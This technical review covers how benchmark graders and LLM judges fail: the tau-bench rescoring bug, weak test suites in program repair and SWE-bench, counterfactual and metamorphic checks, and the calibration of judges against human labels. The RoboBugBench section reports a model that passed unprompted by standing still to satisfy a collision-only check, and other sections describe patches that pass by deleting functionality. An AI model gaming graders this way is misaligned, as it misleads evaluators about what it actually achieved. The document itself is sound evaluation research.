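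Graders give less consistent verdicts when the program under test behaves differently from run to run. Some bugs depend on timing and appear only occasionally, so the grader in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) runs each attack ten times and rejects the patch if any run causes a crash related to the vulnerability. If a bug appears in 20% of runs, a single run misses it 80% of the time, but ten runs miss it only 11% of the time. Repetition also rejects more correct candidates if they can fail by chance. A candidate that passes each run 99% of the time passes ten in a row only about 90% of the time, so the rule lowers *τ* as well as *f*.

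### The tau-bench audit in full

Chen's evaluation code produced the wrong labels because it scored every run again after tau-bench's reward function had overwritten the agent's state. The benchmark's own runner was unaffected. Chen attributes the error to both the unsafe side effect in tau-bench and the repeated scoring in the evaluation code.

The recorded labels showed a database match in 4,194 of 4,320 runs. Chen could not repeat the runs because the model provider didn't offer fixed random seeds or permanent model versions. But the logs contained every action the agents had taken, so Chen replayed those actions against a clean database and compared the result with the reference. Only 2,883 runs matched, which lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay changed 1,244 runs from success to failure and none from failure to success, which is what this fault should produce.

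Two results suggest that the replay was accurate. It reproduced all 33,402 logged tool responses character for character. It also reproduced the recorded labels for all 137 runs in which the agent reached the step limit. Those labels were already right, because reaching the limit meant that the faulty code never ran.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
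| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

The correction changed the leading group. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max were both clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash afterward, but the 1.2-point gap between the two Qwen models is too small to name a winner. The damage varied by task, with a median loss of 19 points and losses of more than 40 points on nine of the 30 tasks. Subtracting a constant from every score would therefore not have repaired the comparison.

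Scoring one finished run twice would have exposed the fault, and so would checking the database after the session. Neither check needs a model call or a human reviewer, and Chen recommends running both automatically in any system that grades agents. The do-nothing control also exposes the fault. Chen built a run in which the agent only says goodbye, and the original code recorded a database match. The benchmark's own runner would have correctly marked the same run as a failure, so controls have to pass through the code that produces the published score.

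### Planting faults in the grader

When a grader passes all these checks, either the grader is sound or the checks are too weak. Mutation testing, a long-established method in software engineering, can help show which. Testers put a fault into a program and see whether the tests catch it. Chen applied the method to the grader, using seven classes of fault in 21 variants, and put each variant into tau-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small synthetic domain.

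There were 63 combinations of variant and target. In 57 of them, Chen showed that the altered grader behaved differently from the correct one. The other six remained unresolved because the change may have had no effect, and no check could detect such a change. The checks caught 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarm on the repaired grader.

| Planted fault | Caught | Check that no other could fully replace |
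|---|---|---|
| Alters the state and never restores it | 9 of 9 | Do-nothing and right-words controls |
| Restores the state only if no error occurs | 9 of 9 | Exception check |
| Fails to restore the list of actions | 9 of 9 | None |
| Lets the order of scoring affect verdicts | 9 of 9 | Order check |
| Accepts everything | 6 of 9 | Do-nothing and right-words controls |
| Ignores the database | 7 of 7 | Do-nothing and right-words controls |
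| Allows no variation in required strings | 5 of 5 | Correct-alternative control |

All three misses involved the same variant, a grader that suppresses an exception raised inside it. The exception check deliberately causes an error and tests how the grader handles it. The check can run only if an error comes out of the grader. None did, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. One remedy would be to record separately that the planted error occurred and to count its disappearance as a failure.

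The table also shows why an evaluator needs both state checks and controls. State checks miss a grader that gives wrong verdicts without altering the state, and controls can miss one that alters the state but happens to give the right verdict. The end-state check exposed the real fault but was redundant on the planted ones, because other checks also caught them.

Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so 54 out of 57 does not estimate how many unknown faults the checks would find. The retail and airline tasks also share grading code. Chen tried to use the method on an independent benchmark, AppWorld, but failed because an outside program could not rebuild the reference solution's end state from AppWorld's logs. AppWorld produces that state only inside its own run loop. Without that state, Chen could not run the control in which the reference solution must pass, although an audit of the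 stored run records can still bound a score. Benchmark developers can avoid this problem by letting outsiders create a fresh environment, run the reference solution in it and call the grader.

### Weak tests in automated program repair

A grader can pass its controls and still accept wrong programs if its tests exercise too little of the program's behaviour. This problem arose in automated program repair long before coding agents existed. GenProg, one of the best-known repair systems, altered a faulty program until it passed a test suite, and its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two defects.

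Of 414 reported patches, 304 gave wrong output even on the inputs in the test suite, and faults in the grader were part of the reason they passed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not that the image was correct. For the PHP language, the grader used the patched version of PHP to run the test script, which was itself written in PHP. A bad patch could make this script crash, and because the grader looked at only part of the exit code, it counted the crash as a pass. Submitting a deliberately broken copy of PHP as a control would have revealed this.

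The other 110 patches passed the tests, but only five were correct, and 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass by removing it. For example, one defect in libtiff was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a known security hole.

To see how little the tests required, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a statement or returning early from a function. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two. A crude baseline like this is a useful control for any benchmark. If it scores as well as a serious system, the tests probably don't measure the intended ability.

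The researchers then repaired the grader, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced no patches. The better tests removed the false successes but did not lead to correct patches, because GenProg's search rarely included any.

### Strengthening tests without rejecting good work

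Coding agents write better patches than GenProg, but their graders have similar faults. Wu and colleagues describe UTBoost, an audit that corrected how SWE-bench's grader read its test logs. Without adding any tests, this correction changed the verdicts on 64 patches in the Lite version and 79 in the Verified version, two versions that partly overlap.

Another audit in their review, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' tests, instead of only the ones the benchmark had selected, showed that 68 were wrong. PatchDiff also searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the reference solution, and found them for 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests.

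A patch that behaves differently from the reference should be investigated, but it isn't necessarily wrong, because the task may allow either behaviour. When reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches, they judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51. The share of wrong patches in this sample could therefore be from 29% to 95%. More testing would not settle the undecided cases unless somebody decided what the program should do.

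*SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to SWE-bench Verified, using the reference solution, code coverage and deliberately altered patches to find gaps in the existing suites. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. The top-ranked agent, which originally scored 78.8%, fell to fifth place. In the first version, however, some of the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour particular to the reference patch, and the researchers had to revise them before reporting the main results.

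For a fixed set of candidates, adding tests that must all pass cannot increase the number accepted. It can lower both *f* and *τ*. Suppose new tests halve *f* from 0.05 to 0.025 and lower *τ* from 0.90 to 0.80. If only 10% of the candidates are correct, precision rises from 67% to 78%. If 80% are correct, the new tests reject, on average, eight more correct candidates and only 0.5 more wrong ones per 100 candidates. A stricter suite is therefore most useful where wrong candidates are common. The evaluator should repeat the correct-alternative control after every addition.

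Passing the reference control is a low standard for new tests. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark for generated tests that Wu and colleagues also review, has 619 tasks and a large pool of patches besides the reference solutions. The best configuration generated tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference solution in 59.3% of tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong in only 9.2% of tasks. This stricter requirement gets harder to meet as more patches are sampled, and the labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, which also have errors. Even so, the gap shows that the reference solution alone is a weak check on a test suite.

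Some test suites accept few incorrect patches. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs in Python, requires a patch both to block an attack and to pass the program's functional tests. Of the 104 patches that met both requirements, reviewers judged 98 equivalent to the developers' fix, a precision of 94%. The other six omitted conditions that the tests never exercised.

Repairing weak test suites can also help in training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened 4,909 of 5,351 suites that accepted shortcuts. The reference solution still had to pass, and every added check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, not from details of the reference. The paper then compared two training runs on 4,889 of the tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The run with the stronger tests scored 59.1 on a benchmark after 200 steps, while the run with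 the original tests had reached no more than 55.5 by step 350. Better tests left GenProg with no patches, but they helped here, presumably because a modern model produces enough correct patches for a stricter suite to reward.

If a coding agent uses tests to revise its patch, those tests can no longer serve as independent evidence that the patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two older models wrote patches that were checked against generated tests. Of the patches that passed, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, more patches passed those tests, but the shares of passing patches that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests, and their results, inaccessible to the agent until it has submitted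 its final patch.

### A bug's signal must vanish when the bug is fixed

An oracle for a bug can be wrong even if it gives a clear signal on the buggy program. The counterfactual check runs the same test on the fixed version and requires the signal to disappear. This check is especially important when the signal is a crash or a printed message, because many things other than the bug can cause either.

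In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Bo Chen (2026) applied this check to a published collection of 102 scripts, each meant to reproduce a known security vulnerability. Many of the scripts contain their own oracle, which prints a message when it detects the vulnerability. Chen compared the vulnerable and patched builds for 30 cases that had produced a signal, such as a crash or this message. In 20 of them, the signal also appeared on the patched build.

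The scripts' own oracles had reported the vulnerability in 17 of the 30 cases, but 11 of those 17 triggers failed the counterfactual check. The oracles also missed four of the ten cases in which the signal correctly vanished. These counts give a *τ* of 0.60 and an *f* of 0.55 within the group. Of the signals the oracles accepted, 35% were specific to the vulnerability, compared with a third of all 30. The oracles' verdicts therefore added almost no information about which signals were genuine.

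A script meant to trigger a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, called a function with a null argument, which can crash any version. The real vulnerability involves a malformed message during a connection. Another script printed its success message without checking anything. The oracle also missed a working attack on the logging library Log4j because it checked for a marker file that the script never created.

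Running the same script on harmless input is a separate control, because a signal may depend on the program's version but not on the attack. Of the 19 cases in which Bo Chen attempted this control, seven still produced the signal. Only two cases in the whole collection had a signal that matched the vulnerability's description and disappeared both on harmless input and on the patched build.

These are exploratory results from one collection, and with so few cases the true *τ* could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The failure count may also be somewhat too high. For some older systems, the software repositories no longer supplied a fix, so the supposedly patched build may still have contained the vulnerability. A signal that remains on such a build is not evidence against the oracle. Before trusting a counterfactual check, an evaluator should confirm that the program being run contains the fix.

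### Relations that need no reference

An evaluator with neither a reference answer nor a fixed version can still find errors by using a metamorphic relation, which specifies how a program's outputs for related inputs must be connected. Software testers have used such relations since 1998.

An evaluator can check a candidate program that computes sines without knowing the sine of 1.234. Because sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*, the program must return the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234, apart from rounding. A candidate that uses only the first three terms of the standard series, *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120, returns 0.9447 for 1.234 and 0.9612 for π − 1.234. Both values look plausible, but they should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

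An incorrect program can still satisfy the relation. One that always returns zero does, and so does one that returns twice the sine. Also checking a known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, rules out both. Testing several relations that fail for different reasons is more useful than testing the same one many times.

Metamorphic relations also apply to graders. If the key holds a single number and the task requires an exact match, two candidates with different numbers cannot both be right. The parser that stops at a comma breaks this rule by accepting both "1,250" and "1,900", and an evaluator can detect the error without knowing the correct answer. If the task allows table rows in any order, reordering them must not change the verdict. An evaluator can run these checks on thousands of stored, unlabelled candidates.

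### A grader built from scratch

Robot software rarely comes with tests of how the robot should behave, so a benchmark for repairing it needs a new oracle. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collects 33 defects in a robot navigation system. Its grader compiles each patch, drives a simulated robot and checks measurements such as the robot's distance from the goal. Building the grader introduced several faults that the controls in this section are designed to catch.

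In an early version, 10 of 15 tasks required only that the robot avoid a collision, which it could do by standing still. Tuzikov predicted that a patch could exploit this fault and wrote one. The grader recorded a repair, although the robot had moved only about 10<sup>−18</sup> metres. A model later used the same strategy unprompted in all five runs. The grader now also checks that behaviour that worked before the patch still works, and none of the three models in the main experiment passed by breaking such behaviour.

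A reviewer then found that the central check on the grader's criteria was mathematically incapable of failing. The paper does not give the formula, but an invented example is a check that the share of successful runs is at most 100%. To find such checks, evaluators can give every check an input that should make it fail and distrust any that still pass.

The third fault lasted about a day. A software change cut the connection that carried the robot's measurements, so every run recorded zeros while the robot drove normally. The data passed two verification steps because both used criteria from the logs and never read the measurements. The grader now checks that the measurements vary before it evaluates their values.

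Tuzikov also wrote 11 counterfeit patches, which suppress the visible failure without repairing the defect, and five correct patches that differ from the reference. The grader accepted all 16. It would have looked excellent if tested only on the five correct patches, but so would a grader that accepts everything. The 11 acceptances do not mean that *f* is close to 1 for ordinary candidates, because Tuzikov wrote the counterfeits using knowledge of the defects and grading criteria that the models did not have.

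Changing how the grader combined its measurements helped somewhat. The original rule checked whether each run fell within a range based on the reference solution. A statistical comparison between the patch's runs and the reference solution's runs rejected four of the 11 counterfeits and none of the five correct patches. With a looser threshold, it rejected seven counterfeits but also one correct patch. The grader also requires a patch to succeed in all three of its runs, so a correct patch that succeeds in 90% of runs passes only 73% of the time. Tuzikov therefore treats the models' repair rates of 24.2% to 36.4% as possibly too high or too low.

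The remaining counterfeits produced measurements too similar to the reference solution's for the grader to tell them apart. One defect made the robot divide by zero when a certain parameter was set to zero. The reference solution replaces the zero with a valid value. The counterfeit reports that it has accepted the new setting but ignores every change, including legitimate ones. Ignoring a legitimate change did not visibly affect how the robot drove, so no threshold or extra run on the same measurements could have separated the two patches. To reject this counterfeit, the grader would have to record the parameter value the robot actually used.

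## Checking a model judge against human labels

A handful of known-answer controls can catch a judge that accepts everything, but cannot measure how often it errs on ordinary candidates. Its errors may depend on the question, the system that answered and how the answer is written. To estimate *τ* and *f*, an evaluator needs to run the judge on a calibration set, which is a sample of real candidates that people have labelled correct or wrong.

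### Building the calibration set

The candidates should come from every system in the comparison, because a judge may be harsher on one system's answers than on another's. They should also include easy and hard tasks and every type of answer, such as numbers, formulas and long explanations. The estimate of *f* depends only on the wrong candidates, and a random sample of 200 candidates from a system that is right 95% of the time will contain only about ten wrong ones. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether models give up their position when challenged, drew its 152 validation items from several models and from both outcomes, so that neither outcome was too rare to study.

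An evaluator can find more wrong candidates by labeling extra ones that the judge rejected, but then has to weight the results. Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 candidates. People label 100 of the accepted ones and find 10 wrong, then label 100 of the 200 rejected ones and find 80 wrong. Without weights, *f* is 10/90, or 11%. But each accepted candidate in the sample represents eight candidates, and each rejected one represents two. The weighted counts are therefore about 80 wrong candidates accepted and 160 rejected, so *f* is 80/240, or 33%.

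The labellers should not know which system produced a candidate or what the judge decided. At least two people should label each candidate independently, and a third should settle any disagreement after reading their reasons. The evaluator should keep the original labels, because they show how often qualified people disagree.

Humans should also label the same verdict that enters the published score. The judges in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) make several small decisions and combine them into one label. The researchers had four people and two AI models check the combined labels, because a combined label can be wrong even when most of the small decisions are right. If a label requires five independent decisions and each is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time.

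A judge sometimes returns no verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, one judge's safety filter blocked verdicts on a disproportionate number of the responses that violated the standard. Excluding such cases would hide the judge's weakness on the candidates that matter most. The evaluator should report the number of missing verdicts and treat them the same way the real evaluation will.

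### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are correct. Three very different judges can all agree with the human labels 90% of the time:

| Judge | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Agreement | *τ* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misses half the errors | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
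| Catches nearly all errors | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here the judges' kappas are 0, 0.44 and 0.59, which is a sensible ranking. But kappa also depends on the base rate, even when a judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with *τ* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10 has a kappa of 0.80 if half the candidates are correct, 0.59 if 90% are, and 0.14 if 99% are.

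*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends the average of *τ* and 1 − *f*, which does not depend on the base rate. This average ranks judges in the same order as *τ* − *f*, which sets the strength of the learning signal in training. But judges with the same balanced accuracy can differ in precision, which matters for selection. A judge with *τ* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05 has the same balanced accuracy as one with *τ* = 0.86 and *f* = 0.01, but when 10% of candidates are correct, the first has a precision of 67% and the second 91%. It is better to report both *τ* and *f*.

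*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that language models checking the BLiMP benchmark agreed closely with people but missed most of the defective pairs. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. Models that had to choose the better sentence agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs as defective, when 5.5% were, so it caught at most 31% of the defective pairs. On a measure that combines how many defects a checker finds with how many of its flags are right, no model did better than a single person.

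The direction of the errors matters too. In *UDHRBench*, the judge Fanar, given no examples to follow, missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Another judge mostly made the opposite mistake. Papers also differ in what they call a positive. A missed violation is a "false negative" in that benchmark, but it is a false acceptance when the judge is used to approve responses.

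Comparing the judge's labels with the human ones category by category can reveal faults that are easy to fix. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge labeled 158 of 521 citation fields as fabricated, and the human annotator agreed on only 98 of them. The judge treated every mismatch in publication type as a fabrication, and it also flagged citations that gave the identifier of a preprint instead of the published version. To check whether these errors affected their conclusions, the researchers ranked the models using only the 94.1% of fields that exact matching had settled without the judge, and the ranking was the same.

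### Questions that the judge cannot solve

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the answer itself, so it is likely to grade badly on questions it cannot answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 responses from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response. The researchers also had the judges answer the questions, then compared each judge's kappa on the questions it got right with its kappa on those it got wrong.

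| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, own answer as reference | Not solved, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

A human-written reference helped most on the questions the judge could not solve. It also let a small judge outperform a large one. Over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own answers as references had 0.52.

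The reference has to be correct, but a person need not have written it. The researchers compared types of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Unverified references are risky. The researchers took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversation, along with references written by GPT-4, and 15 of those references were wrong or inconsistent.

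The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves. This happened with every type of reference, though human references narrowed the gap. If a system in the comparison is the same model as the judge or closely related to it, the evaluator should report *f* for that system separately.

The analysts had the same human references as the judges, so a mistake in a reference could have misled both and raised their agreement. Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong responses, which may differ between the solved and unsolved questions. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.48 over all questions, higher than on either group alone. Comparing references on the same group of questions is therefore safer than comparing groups. All the judges date from 2024. Newer ones would solve more of these questions but would presumably have the same difficulty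 with questions beyond their own ability.

### Judges that override the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. A plausible swap might replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. A random swap could replace him with any person from the same dataset, including someone unconnected to football.

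For each question, the researchers wrote one candidate that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. They then had the judge grade both candidates against each reference. The task was to decide whether the candidate agreed with the supplied reference, so the right verdicts reverse when the reference changes. Human annotators checked the material. The study covered 13 judges and four sets of questions, and the effect was usually largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

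| Judge | Accuracy before and after random swap | Accuracy before and after plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Half of the candidates match each reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, so it accepted matching and contradicting candidates about equally often. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was only 36.2%, which implies that *τ* − *f* was about −0.28, so it accepted contradicting candidates more often than matching ones.

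Accuracy probably dropped because the judges relied on what they had learned in training. The drop nearly disappeared when the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement reference. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for questions about facts that change quickly.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. After random swaps on SciQ, a stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66.2 points but reduced the drop after plausible swaps on all four question sets.

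Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem. This holds for model size within the families they tested, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version. An evaluator using a recent judge should test for the problem rather than assume the judge has it.

Real references are seldom so absurd, and a judge that overrides a wrong one may reach the right verdict. Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge do this. But such a judge may also override right references on questions where it is mistaken, which are where it most needs a reference. A safer design has the judge grade strictly against the reference and record any doubts about it in a separate field. People can then use the doubts to audit the answer key without the judge changing any scores.

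Swapping reference answers is also an easy way to test a judge on cases where the correct verdict is known. The evaluator takes a few dozen questions, replaces each reference answer, and writes a candidate answer that matches the replacement. The judge should accept the new candidate and reject the one that matched the original reference.

### When the choice of judge changes the ranking

Even a judge that grades against the reference answer may fail to recognise an equivalent one. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this with Omni-MATH-2, their cleaned version of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. They had five models answer 4,181 problems and graded the answers with both Omni-Judge, a small model that the original benchmark's developers had trained for the purpose, and GPT-5 mini, a newer general model.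 The last column gives the gap between the judges on the hardest quarter of the problems.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference in points | Difference on hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 | −9.7 |
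| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with GPT-5 mini as the judge, but Kimi K2 Thinking ranks first with Omni-Judge. The judging error is differential, because switching to Omni-Judge lowered Gemini's score by 12 points on the hardest problems and raised Kimi's by almost four.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 of these, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 disagreements (96.4%), mostly because it could not determine whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 even though the reference answer, 1/2 + √93/6, is the same number.

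The judges disagreed on only 8% of GPT-5's answers, so the audit implies that Omni-Judge was wrong on about 6.5% of all GPT-5's answers, not 96.4%, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. Its errors also went in both directions. GPT-5's scores from the two judges differ by only about 44 answers, so of the 338 disagreements, Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. These disagreements mostly cancel in the total score, which makes Omni-Judge look far more accurate on GPT-5 than it was.

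The audit also covered only GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5's score changed little with the choice of judge. Nobody checked the disagreements about Gemini 3 Pro, whose score changed the most. Omni-Judge was probably wrong there too, but an evaluator who wanted to defend the new ranking would have to label some of Gemini's answers.

Auditing only the cases where judges disagree misses the errors they share. The researchers set aside problems that refer to a missing image. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so an audit of disagreements would have examined only one of them. A calibration set should therefore include candidates on which all the judges agree.

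### Why adding judges can fail

Evaluators often use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. This may seem low, but for *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is:

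effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Hossain and colleagues report that ten judges with correlated errors are worth about 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, a difference that looked statistically significant no longer did after accounting for shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and that the panel was no better or only negligibly better than its best member.

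Requiring more than a majority does not necessarily help. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check outputs from other models. The 14 unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid outputs and 26% of the invalid ones. If an evaluator required unanimous acceptance, *τ* would therefore fall to about 0.58, and *f* would still be 0.26.

Iyengar gives the exact condition under which majority voting lowers precision. Let *τ*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> be the rates for a single judge call, and *τ*<sub>k</sub> and *f*<sub>k</sub> the rates for the majority of *k* calls. Voting lowers the precision of the accepted candidates if:

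*f*<sub>k</sub> / *f*<sub>1</sub> > *τ*<sub>k</sub> / *τ*<sub>1</sub>

Voting does harm if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This can happen because a majority vote amplifies the verdict that most calls to the judge would give. An answer that passes 75% of single calls will nearly always pass a vote over many calls, whether it is right or wrong.

For a numerical example, suppose 40% of the candidates are correct. Of the wrong ones, 60% are persuasive and pass a call 75% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. A single call then has *f* = 0.47, and a vote over very many calls has *f* = 0.60, which is 1.28 times as high. Whether this lowers precision depends on the correct candidates:

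| Correct candidates | *τ*, one call | *τ*, many calls | Precision, one call | Precision, many calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass and 10% never do | 0.90 | 0.90 | 56% | 50% |
| Each passes a call 60% of the time | 0.60 | 1.00 | 46% | 53% |

Voting adds only false acceptances if the judges already agree about the correct candidates. If their verdicts on the correct candidates vary but are mostly acceptances, voting raises *τ* more than it raises *f*, and precision improves.

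Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight model judges. On the competition problems of MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026, so the condition held. The practical harm was small, mainly the money wasted on extra calls. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but average precision hardly changed, and the success rate of the selected answers moved by at most 0.3 points.

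On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the condition did not hold. Nine calls multiplied false acceptances by 0.75 and true acceptances by 1.07. The success rate rose by 1.2 points when choosing among 4 candidates and by 4.8 points among 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates overestimated the gain with 64 candidates, at 10 points, because it ignored how those rates varied with question difficulty. This is a good reason to report *τ* and *f* by difficulty.

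An evaluator can check the condition by running the panel on the calibration set. The evaluator can also use the same data to test whether a different voting rule would do better, but should choose the rule before applying it to new candidates.

### When people disagree

Human labels are an imperfect oracle too, and small errors in them can seriously distort an estimate of *f*. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and the labellers mark 3% of those as incorrect but make no other mistakes. They would label 127 candidates as incorrect, 27 of which are correct. A perfect judge would accept those 27, so its measured false-accept rate would be 27/127, or 21%, when its true rate is zero.

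Rechecking the cases where the judge and the labels disagree would correct this. The reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, as in an audit of answer keys.

People may disagree because one of them was careless or lacked some knowledge, which discussion or better instructions can fix, or because the criteria allow two readings. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, the kappa between two people judging whether a model had given in was only 0.395, and the judge's kappa with people on the same items was 0.405 to 0.469. Most of the disagreement concerned partial concessions. The researchers reasonably blame the vague boundary of what counts as giving in more than the judge, but only 30 items had two human labels, so these kappas are very uncertain.

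A better-defined task can produce much higher agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts on three scores. The kappa between judge and experts was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts on each score. This supports using the judges but doesn't prove they are unbiased. A judge with the same kappa as a pair of experts may consistently favour one system, even if the experts' disagreements are random.

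When annotators still disagree after discussion, the evaluator should keep all the labels instead of forcing a single one. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of cases in which their annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure. Dropping these cases gives cleaner estimates, but only for clear cases, and the judge in a real evaluation has to assess unclear ones too.

An alternative is to calculate the rates under each reading. Suppose people agree that 60 candidates are correct and 25 are wrong, but cannot settle another 15. The judge accepts 57 of the correct ones, 2 of the wrong ones and 10 of the disputed ones. If the disputed candidates count as correct, *τ* is 0.89 and *f* is 0.08. If they count as wrong, *τ* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.30. More labels of the same kind would not narrow that range, because somebody has to decide what the criteria mean.

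### Auditing with people and with a second model

A second model can check far more candidates than people can, but its disagreements with the judge are harder to interpret. Wang and Mahjoubfar (2026), in *AMIGO*, used audits by people and by a second model. In their benchmark, a model asks yes-or-no questions to work out which dress a user has chosen from a gallery of similar ones. The oracle, a vision model, looks at the chosen dress and answers yes, no or unsure.

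A fashion expert independently answered 500 of these questions and agreed with the oracle on 95.2%. The researchers then ran the same oracle with a different underlying model on 3,327 questions, and it agreed with the original on 90.8%. Using the second model as the only check would have made the oracle look nearly twice as unreliable as the expert found it. Some of the disagreements were probably the second model's own mistakes. Errors shared by the two models would instead make the oracle look more reliable than it is.

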